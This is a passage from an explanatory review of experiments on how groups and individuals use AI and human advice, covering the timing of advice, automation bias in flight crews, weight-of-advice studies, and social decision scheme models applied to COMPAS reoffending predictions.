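The conditions also differed in time, with AI-first teams getting two minutes to weigh the advice and group-first teams getting one. Natali and colleagues think the shorter time may have led group-first teams to neglect the chatbot. It could also have made them rely on it more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure moved medical professionals' judgments closer to the AI's predictions. Giving both kinds of team the same time after the advice would remove this problem.

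The number of teams is small and unclear. The text reports six teams of four and 22 individuals, which matches the total of 46 students. But the reported tests use 57 answers from AI-first teams and 76 from group-first teams. At 19 puzzles per team, that makes three and four teams, or seven in all. The average of 2.71 women per team also fits seven teams, with 19 women and 9 men, but not six. However, seven teams of four plus 22 individuals would make 50 students, not 46.

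The error figures for the AI-first teams have a smaller mismatch. The paper reports that errors fell from 8.3 to 3.7 per team, but its accuracy figures imply a fall from 8 to 4.

Whichever number is right, the tests treat each puzzle as a separate observation. But a team's answers are related because the same four people gave them, and one very good puzzle-solver can raise the team's score on all 19 puzzles. The comparison of orders is therefore effectively between about three teams and about four. Random assignment cannot be expected to balance ability across so few teams, as the 8-point difference in private answers suggests.

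The paper also describes the AI as a leveller, because those who did worst at first improved most (a correlation of −0.55). Some of this would happen without any AI, because people who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better on a second attempt, and those who score well have less room to improve.

### What happens when advice reaches a team late

The group-first teams corrected at least 13 of their 32 remaining errors after seeing the chatbot's answer, and more than 13 if they also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. This gives little support to the worry that a group that has already settled on an answer will dismiss good advice.

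*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a larger set of decisions. The study recorded 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played in two tournaments. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and talked again before giving a final answer.

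The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and at least one of them was right 77.6% of the time. When the players began with a correct answer, they gave it up for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. When they began with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they could have.

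However, in about half of all cases these teams had no answer, or little confidence in the one they had, before seeing the AI answers, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Teams were much less likely to give up a wrong answer when one of the AIs repeated it, and in those cases they missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Quiz questions also make good advice easy to recognise, since a player who has forgotten a name may know it on sight. Gor and colleagues did not test teams that saw the AI answers first, so their results show that late advice can help a great deal, but not whether earlier advice would have helped more.

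Two laboratory experiments did vary the timing. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gave teams a prediction task and supplied an algorithm's advice earlier or later in their work. When the advice came early, teams adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the available facts related to the outcome.

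The second experiment repeated the comparison and varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, teams that received its advice early still relied on it more. They had less reasoning of their own to weigh against it, and they performed worse. This is consistent with early advice making people follow both good and bad recommendations more often. If so, a team needs to know how good its adviser is to tell which order will work better.

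The researchers also suggest that delaying the advice helps a team build expertise over time. That would be a reason to accept somewhat worse decisions at first, for example while training new staff. A team that will make only one decision together has less to gain from the delay.

AI that supplies ideas rather than answers can cause a different problem when teams get it late. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to design products. Each team had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review its work. Some teams could use a language model only during the search and others only during selection, so both groups had it for 15 minutes. The two groups used it about equally, making 14.9 and 13.8 queries per team.

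Expert raters scored the early teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher for creativity than the late teams' proposals. The late teams did not do detectably better than teams with no AI, and teams that had the model throughout did no better than those that had it only early.

The late teams did use the AI. They spent 29% of their queries during selection on generating new ideas, compared with 11% for the early teams, which had used the AI from the start. They also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. Only 5% of the text they submitted had existed before selection began, compared with 71% for the early teams.

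Huang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The team compares an early idea with all the others when choosing the final set. When an idea arrives late, comparing it properly would take scarce time away from developing the proposals the team already has. If the team expects some credit for each extra proposal, it keeps the late idea without comparing it.

To see why the competition matters, suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best of 4 ideas will then average 80 and the best of 20 about 95, while an idea added later without any comparison will average only 50. In the experiment, early access raised the number of distinct ideas before selection from about 4 to about 20, and the teams cut these to fewer than three proposals.

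The model replied only to the member who had asked, and some late output went into the submission without appearing in the team's chat. A team can guard against this by requiring members to show AI output to the others before using it.

These results suggest that a group should have time to examine advice whenever it comes. In Natali and colleagues' experiment, the teams that received the advice last had less time to examine it. The results do not show that late advice would harm a jury or a medical panel, because a team that must choose "yes" or "no" cannot simply add the AI's answer to its own.

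Advice about how to work, rather than what to answer, may be more useful in the middle of a task than beforehand. Workplace Insight's *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (2017) reports research by Colin Fisher of University College London, which did not involve AI. Groups interrupted with advice shared more critical information and made better decisions than groups given the same advice beforehand. This is probably because people see the point of such advice once they have run into the problem it addresses; delaying a recommended answer does not have the same benefit.

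### Individuals who answer before or after they see the advice

Researchers have more evidence on the timing of advice for people who work alone than for groups. Much of it comes from medicine, and it does not show that one order is best.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a study in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some saw it only after making an initial diagnosis, and some never saw it. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate and the best calibrated, and those who never saw it did worst on both measures. The physicians who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, an ability that groups lacked in the COMPAS experiment.

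A randomised trial with 70 clinicians found no statistically significant difference between answering before seeing the AI's response and answering after. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had clinicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources only. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two orders ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of the AI going first.

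Clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, when they saw the AI's advice before answering (p = 0.026). This was one of several comparisons in an exploratory trial, so the result needs to be replicated. It still casts doubt on the rule that people should always answer before they see the advice.

The trial also found that the AI's answers were anchored to the clinicians'. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system together with the case, and the AI's list of diagnoses then tended to resemble theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard the clinician's answer.

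This matters for any group that plans to consult an AI last. If the group gives the AI its tentative answer, the reply may look like independent confirmation when it was partly shaped by that answer. Everett and colleagues tested an older model, and newer ones may be less easily influenced. With any model, the group can take the simple precaution of asking for the AI's answer before the discussion and keeping it hidden until the members have finished.

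Advice can also arrive too late to have any effect. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made clinical decisions against a countdown, and the system's recommendation appeared partway through. The recommendation was wrong in 102 decisions. In 31 of these, participants submitted an answer before it appeared. In another 34, they submitted a wrong answer after it appeared, but in 26 of those they had already picked the wrong answer, and in only two did they switch to a wrong answer from a correct one or another choice. Counting all 34 as the system's fault would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm. Good advice that arrives at the same point would probably have just as little influence.

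The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they are to adopt AI advice that conflicts with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles to solve before and after seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a 1-to-5 scale, lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. If that rate holds across the scale, the odds for the most confident people are about a ninth of those for the least confident.

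That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but these participants were right only 37.0% of the time before the advice, and they rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, still far below the 76% they had been told to expect from the AI. They would have done better if they had followed it more often.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed participants each puzzle together with the AI's answer. They chose the puzzles so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what accompanied the answer, while people without AI scored 24.6%. The two experiments used different puzzles and participants, so comparing them does not test the effect of order. But the results are consistent with the idea that answering first holds people back when the AI is much better than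 they are.

These results may disagree partly because the tasks differed. A physician who works out a diagnosis learns things that help in judging the AI's reasoning, while a person who guesses at a visual puzzle learns very little and may still defend the guess. Answering first should therefore help most when people have relevant expertise and enough time to use it.

### Older methods that begin with private judgments

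Groups had reasons to collect private judgments before AI advice existed. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) lists three familiar problems in group brainstorming: members leave the effort to others, hold back in front of the group, and have to wait their turn to speak, which slows the flow of ideas. Writing alone first reduces all three and keeps the first speaker from influencing what the others write.

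The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, builds a meeting around this step. Members write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time until all are listed, and discuss each one mainly to clarify it. At the end they rank or vote in private, so nobody has to announce a judgment in front of a senior colleague.

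The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with a questionnaire that experts answer anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts may then revise their answers. This continues for two or more rounds. The experts can learn from each other's arguments without knowing who made them, though a summary that shows the most common answer can still create pressure to conform.

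In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. It outperformed a simple pooling of separate judgments in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two, so the exchange between rounds seems to help. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Much of the early evidence on the nominal group technique concerns how many ideas groups produce, which is a weaker guide to whether they choose the right one.

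*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared 391 small-group discussions. Some participants first reflected with a chatbot that structured their thinking without steering them to a view, some reflected unaided, and some went straight into the discussion. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after chatbot-guided reflection than after no reflection, and 0.27 higher than after unaided reflection. These figures imply that unaided reflection made almost no difference.

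Guided reflection improved discussion most in groups whose members disagreed. The researchers scored the discussions using an index of how well people justify their views and engage with those of others, but a more respectful and better-argued discussion does not necessarily lead to a more accurate decision.

Collecting members' unaided private answers may be worthwhile even if it does not improve the discussion, because the answers preserve information that could be lost in the discussion. The answers are independent only if members write them before consulting the AI, since people who have all read the same recommendation may repeat the same mistake.

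The strictest way to protect private judgment is never to show people the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer as advice. This held in a comparison with more than 50,000 decisions by people who saw explanations along with the advice. People who disagreed with correct advice rejected it too often, whereas the tiebreaker frequently sided with the AI when the AI was right.

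Suppose that in choices between two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, the first person and the tiebreaker are each right 70% of the time, and the errors of all three are unrelated. The first person and the AI will both be right in 56% of cases and will disagree in 38%. The tiebreaker gets 70% of those disagreements right, which adds 26.6 points, so the final decision is right in 82.6% of cases, slightly more often than the AI alone.

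If the two people are only guessing, the same calculation gives 65%, and they would do much better to accept the AI's answer every time. In the experiments, too, the procedure lost its advantage when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. Unaided people did no better than that when assessing the defendants in Chiang and colleagues' pilot, so protecting their independent judgment would have helped little on those cases.

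## Results from other tasks and other kinds of advice

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, but in a study by Natali and colleagues, puzzle-solving teams less often gave up a correct answer for a chatbot's wrong one than individuals did. Two experiments are too few to show whether groups generally rely on advice more. In earlier psychology research where the advice came from other people, groups used it less than individuals did.

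### Pairs and other people's estimates

Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller compared pairs with individuals in *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people estimated nine quantities related to US geography, population and commerce. Some worked alone, and others talked with a partner and gave a joint estimate. They then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. Each of the two rounds paid $30, minus a dollar for every percentage point of error.

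People who estimate a number rarely end up exactly on the advice, so researchers measure how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses that 40% of households own a pet, and the adviser says 60%. If the final estimate is 46%, the person has moved 6 of the 20 points, which is a weight of 30%. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of zero, and splitting the difference gives 50%. (The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.)

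Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 32.3%, and pairs 19.5%. In the pet example, the individual would end up at about 46.5% and the pair at 43.9%. Pairs were slightly more accurate than individuals before revising their estimates, but not afterward. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did. Pairs were also more confident in their own estimates, and the researchers concluded that this was why they used the advice less.

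### How much weight a pair should give

In 2013 the psychologists Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt objected that a pair's estimate already contains two opinions. If everyone is equally well informed and every opinion counts equally, an individual with one adviser should give the advice half the weight, but a pair with one adviser should give it only a third. They compared these ideal weights with the real ones:

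| Who estimates | Who advises | Ideal weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 50% | 31.6% |
| Individual | Pair | 66.7% | 33.2% |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3% | 19.1% |
| Pair | Pair | 50% | 19.9% |

By this standard, both pairs and individuals used too little advice, and their shortfalls did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). With a single adviser, the shortfall was 14 points for pairs and 18 for individuals. The larger failing was that neither gave much more weight to advice from two people than to advice from one.

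Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the ideal weights assume independent opinions, which these pairs did not have. The partners had started talking without first writing down their own estimates, so each could influence the other. The pairs' average error was about 17% larger than the error from averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately.

Minson and Mueller also calculated which weights would have produced the correct answers. Pairs should have given an individual's estimate 52.9% of the weight, and individuals should have given a pair's estimate 47.1%. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, so a pair's estimate was worth about as much as one person's, and pairs had no good reason to use advice less than individuals did.

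Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, returned to the dispute with three experiments on 303 pairs and 194 individuals. Pairs gave advice less weight every time:

| Experiment | Individuals | Pairs who talked at once | Pairs who first wrote private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 23% | |
| Second | 31% | 21% | 19% |
| Third | 30% | 23% | 21% |

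Private estimates made no reliable difference to the weight that pairs gave to advice. Whether the pairs' confidence was justified also made little difference. On the nine original questions in the first experiment, pairs and individuals were equally accurate before the advice, with average errors of 15.8 points, but pairs gave the advice a weight of 22% and individuals 34%. On three new questions, which the researchers chose because people guess too high about as often as too low, pairs were off by 32% and individuals by 56%. The weights on these questions were 23% and 40%, a somewhat larger gap, but not reliably so.

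Schultze and colleagues think that pairs give advice less weight because they believe two people judge better than one, but that they cannot tell when their two opinions are not independent. In all three experiments, pairs gave advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals did, which fits this explanation well because it is the right ratio for two independent opinions. The explanation is still inferred from how people behaved, not from a direct measurement of what they believed.

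Confidence explained less than the 2012 experiment had suggested. It accounted for about a sixth of the difference between pairs and individuals in the first new experiment, and for no detectable part of it in the second.

In a yes-or-no task, a low weight of advice doesn't necessarily mean low reliance, because a small change in an estimate can flip the answer and a large one may not. Suppose an algorithm puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 20%. A pair that starts at 52% and gives the algorithm a weight of 20% ends at 45.6%, and switches from "will reoffend" to "will not". An individual who starts at 70% and gives it a weight of 32% ends at 54% and doesn't switch. The individual gave the advice more weight, but only the pair's decision matches it. On cases as uncertain as the Broward County defendants, many people may start close to 50%.

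### Two-person crews with an automated aid

In an early direct test from aviation research, Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether two people monitoring an automated system are less prone to automation bias than one. They found that crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its directives when other information contradicted them.

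Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in more detail. The participants were 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. In four trials of a computer flight simulation, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid announced events that required them to press a button. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

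On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%). Crew size had no significant effect on either number. If two people each miss 31% of events and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a two-person crew should miss about 0.6 of the six. Adding a second member evidently reduced missed events by much less than this.

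That may be because of how the experiment divided the work. The pilot flew the simulation and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor it and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task, but did not measure it. A busy co-pilot might miss events without loafing. The crews also did not have to discuss a directive before following it, so the result is weak evidence about groups that deliberate.

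The experiment could also have missed a real difference. Judging from the spread of the scores, a gap of less than about 0.75 wrong directives out of six would usually not have been statistically significant. The 15-point rise in over-reliance that Chiang and colleagues found would correspond to 0.9 directives, which an experiment of this size would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting.

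Participants who learned beforehand about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Those told only that they must verify every directive followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen did not reliably help either. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

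Every crew and every solo participant had the aid, so this experiment cannot show how many of the errors it caused. Another experiment in the same report compared participants with and without the aid, but only among people working alone. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and those without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100.

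### Pairs planning a trip with AI help

Studies of AI advice for groups often don't include individuals working alone. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, recruited 256 people online and paired them to find the best of ten travel routes within time and budget limits. Each pair planned three trips. The AI recommended the right route for two of them and a wrong one for the other.

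Pairs chose a route by weighing either four or eight factors, such as fares, traffic and weather. They received either exact information or, for some factors, only ranges and probabilities. In every condition, each partner first chose a route privately, then the pair discussed their choices, saw the AI's recommendation, and talked again until they agreed.

| | Private choices correct | Pairs' final choices correct | Agreement with the AI |
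|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight factors | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain information | 45% | 51% | 43% |

(Each row averages over the other variation.)

Both difficulties made pairs less accurate, and uncertainty lowered their accuracy more. With exact information, pairs were right far more often than the AI. Even if they accepted all of its correct recommendations, they must have found the right route in at least 73% of the cases where it was wrong. With uncertain information, pairs would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. They agreed with it only 43% of the time, although it was right 67% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 35% of its correct recommendations.

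The drop in agreement from 65% to 43% could come entirely from the drop in the pairs' own accuracy, since pairs that work out the right route will often match a mostly correct AI whether or not they trust it. Lower agreement therefore need not mean that uncertainty made people trust the AI less.

The gains of 3 to 7 points between private and final choices are also hard to attribute. Pairs never gave a joint answer before the advice, so the gains combine the effects of the first discussion, the AI advice and the second discussion.

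Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also report that pairs were more efficient (accuracy divided by time) on the complex trips. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which show lower accuracy on those trips and almost the same time (477 seconds compared with 483).

The experiment shows that the task strongly affects how well pairs do with AI advice. Because no individuals used the AI alone, it is unclear whether pairs rely on the advice more than one person would.

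*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, studied an algorithm that supported small teams, mostly of four to six workers, in decisions about investigations. It also lacked a comparison with individuals, because state law required teams to make these decisions. Instead, it used day-to-day changes in team size to compare smaller and larger teams. The algorithm's benefits appeared larger in bigger teams, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

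### Teams that develop ideas with AI

The largest experiment to compare individuals and teams, each with and without AI, is about inventing products. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. They worked on real problems from their own business units, and specialists rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from.

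The results, in standard deviations above individuals without AI, were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0 | 0.37 |
| Teams | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as teams without it. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations and that of teams by 0.15, and the gain for teams could be due to chance (p = 0.242). Even with hundreds of participants, the experiment does not establish whether AI helps individuals more than teams. The reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains that runs from about 0.55 standard deviations in favour of individuals to 0.10 in favour of teams.

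About 15% of proposals from teams with AI ranked in the top 10% of all submissions, compared with 5.8% of those from individuals without AI. Teams with AI also had a higher share than individuals with AI, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.061).

These results don't measure reliance the way the experiments on defendants or puzzles do, because a product proposal has no single right answer. People can take half of an AI's idea, rewrite it, or use it to think of something else, and a bad suggestion does little harm if they ignore it. Someone judging a recommendation has to accept or reject it, and accepting a wrong one produces an error. The researchers did measure how many of the submitted sentences came almost unchanged from the chatbot. Many participants took more than three quarters of their text from it and some took none, but copying a lot of text is not over-reliance if the text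 is good.

One step of the task resembled judging, because participants produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Teams without AI picked the idea that raters thought best about 50% of the time, while people with AI, alone or in teams, did so about 37% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. AI users still ended up with better ideas because their five ideas were better on average.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's approval may have made people less critical, or that people understand ideas less deeply when a machine helped to produce them. They did not test either explanation. They also note that participants may not have used the AI to choose an idea, in which case this step shows how people judge ideas they developed with AI rather than how they respond to advice about which idea is best.

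### Why the results differ

Four of the experiments compare groups and individuals who received advice about a question with a right answer, and they point in different directions:

| | *The Cost of Collaboration* | Skitka and colleagues | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Rough guesses at unfamiliar figures | Easy for anyone who looks at the gauges | Very hard; 47.5% right unaided | Moderate; pooled answers 50% to 58% right |
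| Can members show that an answer is right? | Not without looking it up | Yes, from the gauges or map | No | Often |
| Adviser | People of similar ability | An aid described as highly reliable | Right in 56.7% of cases | Right on 68.4% of puzzles |
| Opinion before the advice? | Yes, a joint one for pairs | No | Not required | Yes |
| Groups compared with individuals | Less weight on advice | No reliable difference in errors | Higher reliance | Less automation bias |

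The quality of the adviser cannot explain the pattern by itself. The advisers in the 2012 experiment were about as accurate as the people they advised, and so was COMPAS in the practice cases, where participants could see its record. Yet pairs used the advice in the 2012 experiment less than individuals did, while groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did.

The results fit better with whether members could show that an answer was right. Someone who solves a puzzle can explain the solution to teammates, so the team can reject a wrong recommendation. An individual who misses the solution has no such help. By contrast, nobody could prove that a defendant would reoffend. But the flight crews had gauges that were always correct and still made as many errors as people working alone, so being able to prove an answer helps little unless somebody checks it.

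The timing of people's opinions could also help explain these results. In both experiments where groups resisted advice more than individuals did, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The pairs in the 2012 experiment had already agreed on an estimate, so unlike some of Chiang and colleagues' groups, they didn't need the advice to settle a disagreement. They may also have wanted to defend their joint estimate.

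These explanations fit the results, but several others would fit equally well because the four experiments differ in almost every row of the table. For example, the results could depend on the source of the advice, since pairs might discount a stranger's guess but defer to a computer. None of the experiments tested this by giving groups and individuals the same advice, sometimes labeled as coming from a person and sometimes from a computer.

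Researchers tested only narrower explanations. Schultze and colleagues had some pairs write private estimates before talking and others start talking immediately, and found no detectable difference in how the pairs used advice. But every pair agreed on an estimate before receiving advice, so the study did not test what happens when advice comes first. Its tests of confidence relied on a statistical association, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes people's confidence. Skitka's experiment taught people about automation bias, and this reduced one kind of error. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju varied the difficulty of the task but had no individuals working alone, so they could not see whether a harder task widens the gap between groups and individuals.

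A small change to the reoffending experiment would test the effect of timing directly. Half of the individuals and half of the groups would answer before seeing the COMPAS prediction, and the rest would see it from the start. If groups followed the prediction more than individuals only when they saw it from the start, timing would be a cause of the difference. If groups followed it more in both conditions, something else would have to explain the difference, perhaps the need for group members to agree.

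## How members' opinions become a group decision

Groups that must agree could follow AI advice more often than individuals do, even if discussion changed nobody's opinion of the AI. When two people disagree about a defendant, one has to give way, so how often the group follows the advice depends on whether the person who gives way is usually the one who agrees with the AI. Psychologists can calculate this effect from the opinions members bring to the discussion.

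### From separate opinions to one answer

James Davis introduced social decision scheme theory in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). The researcher starts with the chance that one person picks each option and uses it to calculate how often a randomly composed group will begin with each possible split of opinion. For each split, a decision scheme then gives the chance that the group reaches each final answer.

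In the reoffending experiment, individuals followed wrong advice in 53% of cases. Call this share *p*. If three such people form their opinions independently, all three will initially favour the wrong advice with probability *p*³, and exactly two will with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The table applies three simple schemes to the possible splits:

| Members who favour the wrong advice | Chance of this split | Majority | "Truth wins" | Advice wins any disagreement |
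|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 14.9% | Follow | Follow | Follow |
| Two | 39.6% | Follow | Reject | Follow |
| One | 35.1% | Reject | Reject | Follow |
| None | 10.4% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Over-reliance** | | **54.5%** | **14.9%** | **89.6%** |

The bottom row is the total probability of the splits in which the group follows the advice. For a majority vote, the total simplifies to 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.545. "Truth wins" means one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the others. The same three people could therefore show over-reliance of 15% or 90%, depending on how they settle disagreements.

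Requiring unanimity determines when a group may stop talking but not which members give way, so it doesn't determine the figures in this table. Only a quarter of these groups would be unanimous from the start. If the advice stands unless all three members reject it, the last column applies. If the group follows the advice only when all three accept it, over-reliance falls to 15%, but the group also follows only 25% of correct advice (based on the 63% rate at which individuals followed it). Chiang and colleagues gave their groups no default of either kind.

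A decision scheme is broader than a formal voting rule. It summarises everything that happens between the first opinions and the final answer, including persuasion and pressure to conform (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996, *Bias in Judgment*). For example, criminal juries often have to be unanimous, but a side that starts with two thirds of the jurors nearly always wins. For this reason, *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) recommends that researchers learn the scheme from data.

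### When groups amplify a bias and when they reduce it

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared how biased groups and individuals are. The studies covered 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Groups were sometimes more biased than individuals, sometimes less and sometimes about the same. More bias was the most common result, but not by enough to make it a rule. The researchers therefore used Davis's theory to calculate when to expect each result.

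Deciding by majority amplifies whichever opinion is already more common. If 70% of people would follow a piece of wrong advice, a majority of three will follow it 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. If only 30% would follow it, the figures are 22% and 8%. A group that decides this way is therefore less likely than an individual to follow wrong advice when most people would reject it, and more likely when most would accept it. Adding members strengthens the effect in both cases.

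The same process can amplify the effect of a piece of information when members are closely divided and reduce it when most of them agree. Suppose hostile press coverage, which jurors ought to ignore, raises the share who would convict by 10 percentage points. If that share rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that a three-person jury deciding by majority vote will convict rises from 43% to 57%, or about 15 points. If the share rises from 5% to 15%, the jury's chance of convicting rises from about 1% to 6%, or about 5 points.

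Kerr and colleagues used this to reinterpret a 1978 experiment by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller, which seemed to show that deliberation removes bias. Mock jurors judged a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of 12, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan thought the discussion had directed jurors' attention to the proper evidence. But the experimenters had made the evidence either strong or weak, so opinions were already fairly extreme, and a majority process would have shrunk the difference anyway. On this analysis, Kaplan and Miller's conclusion should hold only for relatively extreme cases, according to *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999).

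The reoffending cases were close ones. Individuals who saw the COMPAS predictions matched them about 18 percentage points more often than people in the pilot, who did not see them. If groups of three decided by majority and their members matched the predictions at the same rates, the difference would be 26 points. The majority process would amplify the effect of the advice by almost half, but it would raise over-reliance only from 53% to 54.5%. Kerr and colleagues found that, for other biases too, whether groups look more biased than individuals can depend on how researchers define the bias.

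Groups can also exaggerate sensible habits. In the experiment reported in *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments*, people combined a base rate (how common an outcome is in general) with information about a particular case. When individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it even more. When the case information came from an inaccurate source, individuals neglected the case information instead, and groups did so even more. A group might therefore discount a poor AI more than its members would alone, if most of them already distrust it.

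### Majorities of three and pairs that let the AI decide

A majority vote does not explain the groups in the reoffending experiment, whose over-reliance was 68% rather than 54.5%. However, 43 of the 92 groups ended the experiment as pairs, and two people who disagree have no majority. The chat logs show that some groups settled disagreements by accepting the COMPAS prediction. If every pair did this, it would reject the advice only when both members did, and would follow it with probability

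1 − (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.53, this is 0.78. The next table combines the two rules, weighting them by the 49 groups of three and the 43 pairs:

| | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 53% | 63% |
| Majority of three, calculated | 54.5% | 69% |
| Pair with the AI breaking ties, calculated | 78% | 86% |
| All groups, calculated | 65% | 77% |
| All groups, observed | 68% | 76% |

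The calculated figures are close to the observed ones. They show that groups could follow both correct and wrong advice more often than individuals do without trusting the AI more. Nearly all of the increase for wrong advice comes from the tie-break. If pairs tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, the calculation would give 54% for wrong advice and 66% for correct advice.

Chiang and colleagues did not test this illustration, which assumes that members form their opinions independently and are equally likely to follow the advice. But members read the same profile and probably find the same predictions convincing. Suppose people follow wrong advice 30% of the time for half of the defendants and 76% for the other half. The average is still 53%, but pairs would now follow wrong advice 73% of the time, and the figure for all groups would drop from 65% to 62%.

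The close match could also be partly luck. The individual rate of 53% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 60%. The calculation gives a group rate of 57% at the low end of that interval and 74% at the high end. The pairs had also started as groups of three, so they may have made fewer of the decisions than the weighting assumes.

Still, a default answer that wins when opinion is divided has a well-documented parallel in criminal juries. Kerr and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which evenly split juries were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. By law, jurors must give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, so those who favour acquittal have an advantage when neither side has a majority. The groups judging reoffending had no such rule, but the COMPAS prediction may have served as their default.

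Using an AI to break ties can be reasonable. When an AI settles a disagreement between two people, as in the tiebreaker procedure in *Beyond AI advice*, the outcome is the same as a majority vote with the AI as the third voter. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied that procedure to six sets of past decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

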